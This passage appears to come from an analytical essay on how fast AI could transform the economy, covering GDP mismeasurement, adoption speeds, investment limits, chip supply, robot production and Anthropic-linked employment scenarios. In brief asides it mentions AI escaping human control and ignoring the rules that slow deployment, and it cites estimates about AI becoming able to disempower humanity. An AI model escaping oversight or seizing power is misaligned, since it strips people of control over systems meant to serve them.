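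Services that rapidly get cheaper cause a similar problem. Import AI, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, describes research on why the US "AI economy", which it says is growing 2,000 percent a year, is so hard to see in GDP. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. While the sector is small, its growth wouldn't be very visible in GDP even with perfect data. Suppose people spend 0.1 percent of their income on an AI service, and within a year its price falls to one twenty-first and they use 21 times as much. This adds 2 percent to real GDP at the old prices but 0.1 percent at the new ones. US statisticians average the two methods, which gives about 1 percent. If they miss the price drop entirely, they record no growth from the service.

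The economist Philip Trammell thinks the most common complaints about GDP, such as its treatment of free goods, housework and health, can be resolved in principle, but he is more worried about new goods. Nobody could buy a smartphone in 1990 at any price, so the statistics begin with the first smartphones on sale and leave out the gain from having smartphones at all. If AI kept inventing things that people value far more than anything they could buy before, living standards could rise much faster than GDP. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) concludes that economic theory alone can't tell us whether full automation would make measured growth fast.

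These problems make slow GDP growth weaker evidence against a takeoff, but they don't make every prediction of explosive growth defensible. Anyone who forecasts 30 percent GDP growth is forecasting the official statistic, with all its faults. Gains that GDP misses, such as better tutoring and entertainment, also can't pay for power plants or pensions, which depend on the physical goods and income that GDP measures fairly well.

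GDP can also exaggerate how much better off people are, because it counts all new equipment, including replacements for equipment that has worn out. In the earlier example where digital workers cost $15,000 and chips last five years, nearly half of all investment would go to replacing old chips and machines. As an economy moved toward that state, the amount people could consume would grow more slowly than GDP.

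## How fast firms and institutions put AI to use

Davidson expects the takeoff in AI's capabilities to last about three years, but he thinks actual use will take about ten years to spread from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to more than 95 percent. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he says he isn't confident in the ten-year figure, which also assumes that AI does what people want it to. AI that escaped human control could ignore the rules and habits that slow deployment.

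He expects almost no delay in using AI for AI research, because regulators interfere less there and laboratories want to use their best systems at once. So AI capabilities could still take off in three years even if the rest of the economy is slow to adopt AI. The delays in the rest of the economy would determine how much work had changed by then.

### How quickly earlier technologies spread

The use of a new technology usually grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. In a simple version of this S-shaped curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year. Going from 20 to 95 percent adoption raises that ratio from 0.25 to 19, or 76-fold. Over Davidson's ten years, that is growth of about 54 percent a year.

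In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn. In Iowa, hybrids went from 10 to 90 percent of corn acreage in about four years in the late 1930s. Farmers could use the same fields and planters as before, and they saw the higher yields at the first harvest. But seed companies had to breed different hybrids for different climates, and Alabama did not reach 10 percent until the late 1940s.

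Factory electrification took far longer. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and about half in 1919. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Owners first swapped the steam engine for one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order they were used. Many owners put this off until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

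Computers spread slowly too. About a quarter of US workers used one at work in 1984, and about half did in 1997.

| Technology | Measured spread | Years from 20% to 95% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 10% to 90% of acreage in about 4 years | 4 |
| AI, by Davidson's guess | 20% to over 95% of tasks | 10 |
| Electric motors in US factories | 5% to 50% of power in 20 years | 29 |
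| Computers at work in the US | 25% to 50% of workers in 13 years | 51 |

The last figure is an extrapolation, since computers were of no use in many jobs. Still, Davidson's ten years would be about three times as fast as factory electrification. A three-year spread would be faster than that of hybrid corn in Iowa, a single product that farmers could adopt without changing much else.

### What holds adoption back

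Better AI should reduce the work of reorganizing a firm. An agent that can use the firm's existing software, read its documents and ask colleagues questions requires less redesign than a tool that does one isolated step, and it can do much of the integration itself. Davidson's definitions already assume some of this, because they count AI as able to "readily" do a task only if a firm could profitably put it to work on that task within a year. By definition, technical difficulty explains at most about a year of delay for any one task after 100%-AI arrives. Any further delay would come from firms that don't make the change a priority, aren't allowed to make it or can't change everything at once.

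Checking AI's work takes longer to speed up. More capable AI may make fewer mistakes, but its users need a track record to know that. If a system handles 30,000 similar cases without a serious error, its operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000. A large help desk could collect that many cases in a week, but a bank has to wait years to see which mortgages default. Better AI doesn't reduce the number of cases needed, although it can help to check them. It also doesn't settle who is liable. An engineer who signs off on a bridge accepts legal responsibility for it, and somebody would have to accept responsibility for an AI's work.

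Licensing and regulatory approval can take years, even with AI's help. AI can write an application for a new drug in an afternoon, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Davidson suggests that superhuman AI might get around such barriers by honestly persuading regulators that wider use of AI would, for example, cure diseases. That could work where officials have the authority to change the rules. Often they would need a new law first, and they might reasonably distrust arguments from the system seeking approval.

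Workers could resist AI more as it improves, because it would threaten more of their jobs. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024 partly over automation, and their union then won limits on it. Better AI also creates larger gains, which governments and firms could use to compensate people who lose out, but they would have to agree on how.

People may also be reluctant to let AI make important decisions, even when there is strong evidence that it is safe. Davidson thinks much of this caution would be wise, and gives the example of AI running the government. Better AI may not overcome this reluctance. People trust a system more when it performs well, but as it gets more capable, its reasoning becomes harder to check and people consider using it for decisions where mistakes would do more harm.

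### The argument that diffusion sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that delays like these will determine how fast AI changes the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but spread slowly. They divide the process into invention, products, early adoption and wider adaptation. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models (the invention), which led to AI code editors (a product). Some people now use those editors to make simple apps for themselves, and software might eventually become highly personalized for everyone.

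In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow and gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Many of the limits on adoption lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also note that OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its systems, which suggests that even a leading laboratory doesn't expect capability alone to remove the barriers.

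Air traffic control shows how long an institution can go without a useful technology, but it is an extreme case because nobody can set up a competing control tower. In most industries, a company that ignores a much cheaper way of working risks losing its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, courts, schools and utilities, and much weaker for advertising or software.

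Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Davidson about whether slow adoption would hold back AI itself. They expect progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and real-world use. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their work, contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If they are right, slow deployment would also lengthen the capabilities takeoff. This seems least likely for programming and AI research, because laboratories can have their own staff try new systems. For nursing or plumbing, the laboratories would need outside customers to find out what goes wrong.

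### Ways around the delays

People who expect rapid diffusion think that, unlike earlier technologies, very capable AI can help with its own adoption. As Sarma and colleagues describe this view, such systems could adapt to each organization, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. Firms could then put AI into existing jobs without reorganizing first, so its adoption would be more like that of hybrid corn than that of the electric motor, which required firms to rebuild their factories. This is a good answer to the problem of reorganization, but AI would still need permission to do some work, just as a skilled new doctor needs a license.

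New firms can also avoid the reorganization by building around AI from the start. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, found more AI use at younger and more productive firms. But new firms need time to grow. If firms built around AI start with 1 percent of an industry's sales and double their share every year, they have 8 percent after three years and 64 percent after six. That growth could transform an industry within Davidson's ten years, but it would leave most of the industry unchanged during a three-year takeoff.

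Davidson suggests that laboratories may hold back their best systems. A laboratory might prefer to use its AI to speed up research first and sell the results later. Once the research gains ran out, it would have a strong reason to sell, and very capable systems could reach the market all at once. He gives about a 15 percent chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to world output when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. His estimate isn't higher partly because some companies would probably still sell weaker systems to raise money.

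A sudden release of capable AI systems would skip the years in which firms buy mediocre tools and learn their limits. But customers would still have to test the new systems, and regulators would have had less time to prepare for them.

### What firms report now

The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figures come from a Census Bureau survey of a nationally representative sample of businesses, run every two weeks. The survey counts a business if it used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, however little. Figures from before November 2025 are lower partly because the survey then asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

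On the S-shaped curve, growth from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in that time implies that adoption would take about nine years to rise from 20 to 95 percent. This is close to Davidson's ten years, but he was estimating the share of tasks, not businesses. A business can use AI for many years before AI does most of its work, though AI could spread between tasks within a business faster than it spreads to new businesses. The survey therefore makes a three-year spread look unlikely unless adoption speeds up a lot, but it doesn't confirm Davidson's guess.

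The average also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. By October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

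Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. Early in 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the rate that June was close to that. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later. The latest rate of use is slightly above that range.

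Other surveys give much higher numbers because they cover different people or measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are not a random sample of US businesses.

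The gap between trying AI and depending on it is even larger. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is far too little for a takeoff. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of the bank's small-business program. Of those surveyed, 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

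ChatGPT's user counts show how easily people can start using AI. It took two months to reach 100 million users, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But the weekly count includes anyone who uses it once a week, so it doesn't separate casual use from substantial use at work.

Revenue is a better measure of how much AI matters to its buyers. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which multiplies a recent period's sales up to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue is about 0.3 percent of what the world pays its workers. If it tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in about four years, which is how much Davidson estimates 20%-AI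 could add to yearly output. Revenue differs from added output because buyers keep some of the benefit and some of the spending is on experiments. But revenue has recently grown much faster than the share of businesses using AI, because existing customers are spending more. This is the best current evidence that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies.

### More code than software

Software companies should face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than almost any other organizations. Their work is already digital, AI is unusually good at that work, and few of their employees need a license. Two studies of programmers therefore show what happens after adoption under favorable conditions.

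*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for review, and gave developers unlimited use of AI coding tools. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the goal was set. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

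Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and most of the remaining increase came as they used it more. This suggests that people need time to learn how to work with AI, but the models also improved during those months, and the study can't separate the two effects. The gain was about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, which are probably more like most of the economy, it was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

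The extra code also had to go through review. Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose only by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. So the company got past the bottleneck partly by checking less carefully, although later reversals and fixes did not rise relative to the amount of code. Unlike a software company, a hospital or an airline often can't decide for itself to check less carefully.

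He et al. don't know how much the additional code was worth. Demirer, Musolff and Yang come closer to measuring that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of AI coding tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and recorded 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and released only 1.3 times as many finished versions.

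More releases didn't lead to more use of new apps either. The number of new apps grew on three of the four marketplaces in the study and changed little on the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were worse or people need longer to find them. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

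The gap between code and releases is a clear case of weak links, because people still had to review the code and decide what to release. An adoption survey would count all these developers as full users of AI, even though their output of finished software had risen by less than a third. Better AI could narrow the gap by also reviewing code and deciding what to release, if companies allow it.

### A completed takeoff with most work unchanged

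The share of cognitive work that AI actually does is

share done by AI = share AI could do × share of that work firms have handed over

Suppose AI can do 20 percent of cognitive work at the start of takeoff, 45 percent after one year, 75 percent after two and 100 percent after three. Suppose also that, at the start, firms have handed over 10 percent of the work AI can do. In the next table, that adoption rate rises at each of the three speeds from the historical comparison.

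| Speed of adoption | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| Davidson's ten years | 2% | 7% | 16% | 29% | 89% |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 2% | 11% | 38% | 75% | nearly 100% |

At Davidson's speed, people still do 71 percent of cognitive work on the day AI becomes able to do all of it, though AI's share has risen from 2 to 29 percent in three years. Much of the rise comes from the growing range of work that AI can do. If AI's abilities had not improved, its share would have reached only about 6 percent.

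The calculation probably makes adoption look too fast, because it assumes that firms hand over tasks AI learned last month as readily as tasks it has been able to do for years. If firms start from zero on each new task, AI's share in year 3 would be lower. But adoption might speed up as AI improves, especially if one system can take over a whole job, rather than firms handing over its tasks one by one. For AI to do even half of all cognitive work by year 3, the ratio of work firms hand over to work they keep would have to grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year, compared with 1.5 at Davidson's speed and 3 for hybrid corn in Iowa.

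## Chips, power, factories and robots

Firms can hand work to AI only if enough chips exist to run it. A lab can copy a finished system in minutes, but chip plants and power plants take years to build. A three-year takeoff would therefore have to rely mostly on plants that were already running or half built when it began.

### The investment arithmetic

Growth requires investment because capital has to keep up with output and firms have to replace what wears out. If capital and output grow at the same rate,

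investment as a share of GDP = (growth rate + depreciation rate) × capital-output ratio

The capital-output ratio is the value of all machines, buildings and software divided by one year's GDP. The table uses a ratio of 3.5 and depreciation of 5 percent a year, both roughly right for a rich economy.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Investment needed (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 24.5% |
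| 5% | 14 | 35% |
| 15% | 5 | 70% |
| 26% | 3 | 108.5% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 122.5% |

Doubling output in three years would require investing more than the economy produces. Even if people consumed nothing, doubling would take about 3.3 years.

One way out is to get more from each dollar of capital. A factory that runs a single weekday shift uses its machines for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and robots could keep them running for the rest. Suppose AI raises the output of existing capital by 54 percent over three years. Output can then double with 30 percent more capital, which requires investing about 42 percent of GDP a year. China has invested roughly that share for much of this century. But houses are a large part of the capital stock, and AI won't make a house provide much more shelter, so factories and offices would have to improve by more than 54 percent. New technology could help, though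 somebody would still have to build the new machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years.

Another option is to produce things that need little capital. If each extra dollar of yearly output takes one dollar of capital instead of $3.50, doubling output in three years requires investing about 44 percent of GDP, even if a fifth of the new capital wears out every year. Digital workers might need even less capital. If one of Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 AI workers did work worth $60,000 a year, each dollar of yearly output would take 25 cents of capital, not counting the building and the power supply. But people would have to want that much more of what digital workers produce.

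A country can also borrow from abroad. If the US had to invest 108 percent of its GDP and still consumed 75 percent, it would need to borrow 83 percent of its GDP every year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries would have to lend it more than a quarter of their own output. A small country could borrow on this scale much more easily, but the world as a whole can't borrow.

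Investment on this scale might still be worth it. In GATE, which makes rapid expansion of capital costly, the planner's best choice for 2025 was investing $25 trillion in AI, or 24 percent of world output. Epoch AI reports that the share falls to about 15 percent with the model's optional settings for uncertain investors and undervalued research. Actual investment is below 1 percent of world output. The model's builders say they don't know the main reason for the difference. The world could be investing far too little, or investors could see something the model leaves out.

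### Spending and shortages in 2026

Investment in AI is rising fast from that low level. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Their spending in the third quarter was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Building this capacity adds to GDP before the AI does any work. The St. Louis Fed attributed about 1 percentage point of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 percent of the total, to AI-related investment.

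The companies can no longer pay for all of this out of their earnings. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects six of them to spend $800 billion in 2026, but they generated only $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports. In the same article, JPMorgan forecasts that AI investment will nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off. But 52 percent of fund managers in a November survey expected at least one of the big data-center companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*.

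For now, shortages of equipment matter at least as much as shortages of money. AI chips need fast memory right next to them, and Samsung and SK hynix couldn't make as much memory in 2026 as their customers wanted. A Moody's analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026) said data-center companies would have invested more that year if they could have bought more memory. Customers have already reserved nearly all the AI memory that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Connecting a data center to the electricity grid can take years in Northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, so several American projects plan to generate their own power. Key4biz also interprets the US midterm elections as a vote for stricter regulation of data centers.

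New plants would relieve these shortages only slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. A gas-fired power station usually takes two or three years to build once the turbines are available, and manufacturers already have years of orders for large turbines. The two newest American nuclear reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took more than ten years. Solar farms are much quicker to build, often taking a year or two, but they need batteries or backup power to run a data center at night.

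Despite the shortages, computing capacity has grown quickly. OpenAI's data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, Epoch AI reports. OpenAI's computing capacity grew even more, about 17-fold, because chips also improved. If its power use grew at the same rate for three more years, it would reach about 56 gigawatts, more than a tenth of average US electricity use. One company might conceivably get that much power, but several competitors couldn't all get it in three years without an enormous expansion of supply.

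### How many AI workers the chips could run

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2025, Epoch AI used token counts to estimate how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on tasks that AI can already do. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips for running its models. Running GPT-5, these chips could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day.

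How many workers OpenAI's chips could match depends on how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make the chips equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour. On that basis, the chips equal only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

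Each chip could support about 15 AI workers. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 12 million to 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. If 44 percent of them ran models, the same share as at OpenAI, they could support about 90 million AI workers.

The next table projects this figure in two ways. The middle column assumes that capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, the current trend according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The last column assumes the same growth in 2026 and then has chip purchases follow the spending forecasts, rising 60 percent in 2027 and staying level in 2028. It also assumes that a dollar buys 26 percent more computation each year, as in Davidson's model.

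| End of year | AI workers if the trend continues | AI workers if purchases follow spending forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 90 million | 90 million |
| 2026 | 310 million | 310 million |
| 2027 | 1 billion | 0.7 billion |
| 2028 | 3.5 billion | 1.3 billion |

For comparison, about 3.5 billion people work worldwide. The table assumes that no chips wear out, that the share running models stays at 44 percent, and that future AI uses as much computation per task as GPT-5 did. The true numbers could easily be ten times higher or lower, since Epoch AI's interval alone runs from 17 times fewer workers to 40 times more.

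Long tasks would reduce the number of AI workers that chips could run. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40 percent of the world's supply, could produce around 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of background, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. These figures are for Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. An AI that needs a month of project documents as background is therefore much more expensive to run than one that answers short questions. Another method of estimating the number of workers, which assumes that each needs as much computation as a human brain, gives OpenAI only about 100,000 instead of 7 million.

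Better algorithms would raise the numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its compute to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That prediction assumes very rapid algorithmic progress, so it mostly shows how much such progress would matter.

Davidson's takeoff isn't complete until there are enough chips for all cognitive work. If the central estimates are right, a chip shortage wouldn't prevent a takeoff in the late 2020s, though it might delay its end by a few years. At the low end of the range, the shortage would last much longer.

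Chips are probably scarce already. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, about three times as fast as supply, although it warns that its measures of demand are poor. If this continues, the largest models will get more expensive and many users will switch to smaller ones. During a takeoff, the most valuable uses would get the chips first, and AI research would probably be among them.

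### Robots that build robots

AI workers need robots or people to do anything physical. In an *industrial explosion*, AI-directed robots would build more robots and factories, which would build still more. Physical production could then grow without more human workers, just as digital labor grows when a company adds chips.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together can copy themselves about once a year using existing physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The first stage matters most for a three-year takeoff because it needs no robots. For example, someone untrained in plumbing could do many repairs if an expert AI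 watched through a camera and explained each step.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates that output could double about every year. The estimate uses government data on what 402 American industries buy from one another, such as the electricity and ore an aluminum smelter needs. Binder adds the robots and chips required to replace human labor, then calculates how fast the system can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. After allowing for construction delays, doubling still takes well under two years. If the economy reinvests only half its output, doubling takes 20 months. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference, because they are a small part of total output.

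Under the investment formula, these results imply a capital-output ratio of about 0.9, roughly a quarter of today's. The ratio could be this low because an economy devoted to making machines has little use for houses, shops or offices. For the same reason, Binder's fully automated economy differs greatly from any economy that would exist when takeoff began. He measures physical output rather than GDP because prices would change too much for GDP to be meaningful.

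Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. At first, investors would outbid consumers for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive and factories might hire more people. The yearly doubling Binder is best known for would come only after this transition, which is too slow to fit within a three-year takeoff.

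### How fast robots could arrive

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has doubled every six months, but it started from almost nothing. The robots can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or publicity. Companies made about 570,000 ordinary robot arms, which factories have used for decades, and production of those doubles only every eight years.

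Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would first need factories, which take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months. They would also need more precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer goes into a humanoid.

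On these assumptions, Denain and Rivière think producing 1.5 million to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. They consider 5 million to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Wartime production gives some support for growth this fast. During the Second World War, growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, but the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

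Ten million humanoids would be a small workforce. If each worked around the clock and replaced four people, they would replace 40 million, or about 2 percent of the world's two billion manual workers. Even if their number then doubled every year, they would need nearly six more years to replace the rest. This estimate leaves out robots that could help build more robots, but that only becomes important once there are many capable robots. It also leaves out other machines, such as self-driving excavators and arms on wheels, which will probably do much of the work.

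### Materials, energy and weak robots

Binder doesn't think a shortage of minerals would stop an industrial explosion. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect on growth. Oil would run short after output had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. The need for people in some tasks doesn't change his conclusion much either. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before the lack of people held it back.

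These replies are convincing about how large an automated economy could become, but less so about its first three years. An industry can account for a small share of costs and still be slow to expand. Reducers and memory chips make up little of the economy's spending, yet a shortage of either can delay a much larger industry. New mines often take more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Money and AI engineers could shorten that, but probably not to a year.

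The best robots of 2026 fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder argues that their main weakness has been control, not hardware. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and to perform surgery, so a machine can do skilled physical work if something competent directs it. By definition, 100%-AI could do that. Much of the weakness of today's robots is therefore a reason to expect 100%-AI later, more than a reason to expect slow growth after it arrives. Engineers would still have to deal with hands that wear out, poor touch sensors and short battery life.

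If those problems are solved, cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks if it ran around the clock. Such a quick payback would help attract a lot of investment, but the first buyers would still have to wait for factories and parts.

### What can happen before the robots arrive

A takeoff in AI's capabilities doesn't need robots, but it may need many more chips. If the software feedback loop can sustain itself, laboratories could make most of the progress on chips they already have. If it can't, takeoff depends on training compute continuing to grow about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. If the world's chip capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, or 39-fold over the same period, training runs would have to make up the remaining factor of about three by using a larger share of the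 world's chips or running longer. If purchases follow the spending forecasts instead, capacity grows only 14-fold, and the remaining factor is about nine. A company that already uses a tenth of the world's AI compute would find it very hard to make up a factor of nine, although it could still move chips from other uses to training.

AI could also change office work, software and research without an industrial explosion, as long as enough chips exist to run it. In the earlier example based on Jones and Tonetti, growth of 6 to 14 percent a year required no increase in the capital stock. AI could add to that growth by directing physical workers, making them and their equipment more productive.

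Sustaining growth of 30 percent a year is much harder without robots, because it eventually requires far more physical production than people can provide. Even with a sudden breakthrough in robotics at the start of takeoff, robots would probably be doing only a few percent of the world's manual work three years later.

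## Jobs, wages and the division of income

If AI learns office work years before robots can do much physical work, accountants and programmers could lose their jobs while electricians become scarcer and better paid. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large both effects could be in the US by 2030.

The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published these scenarios. Anton Korinek heads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in the results because it gains customers and investors if people believe that AI will take over a large share of cognitive work. That interest matters less for the equations, which are public and mostly standard, than for the inputs, since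 nobody can measure what AI will be doing in 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

### How the model works

The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent of US workers, and everyone else. AI affects only the first group. The division is crude, since it counts registered nurses and schoolteachers as cognitive workers and leaves out any effect of AI on a building contractor's paperwork.

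The share of all work done with AI is the share of tasks that AI can affect multiplied by how often people use it for those tasks. Each use raises productivity. AI either helps a worker with the task or automates it, in which case the task moves from labor to capital. Automating some tasks also creates new ones for people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so unimproved tasks limit output, as in the earlier examples of weak links.

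When demand for cognitive workers falls, employers would keep all of them if wages fell far enough. But pay closes only half of the gap to that lower wage each year, so employers lay off the workers they don't want at the current rate. These workers then have trouble moving into other occupations. In normal times, looking for work outside one's own group is only about 17 percent as effective as looking inside it. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 4 percent in the extreme scenario, because a great many people would be looking at once for jobs that other employers hadn't created yet.

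| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Share of all work done with AI** | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work | 1.35× | 1.57× | 2.2× |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
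| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth over four years, and hardly anyone loses a job because of it. In the substantial scenario, the economy would grow faster than in the best year of the 1990s, and the US has absorbed job losses of that size before. Labor's share of income would still fall by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

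The extreme scenario has no precedent. In it, roughly 13 fewer out of every 100 people in the labor force hold cognitive jobs than in mid-2026. About five of those 13 have found other work and eight are unemployed. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* suggests that this scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. The ratio of use to non-use on the S-shaped curve from the section on diffusion would have to multiply by about 2.1 each year, faster than Davidson's guess but slower than hybrid corn in Iowa. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR that he expects AI to become extremely good but to enter the economy more slowly.

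Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran their answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP increase ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

### Why labor's share falls by 15 points

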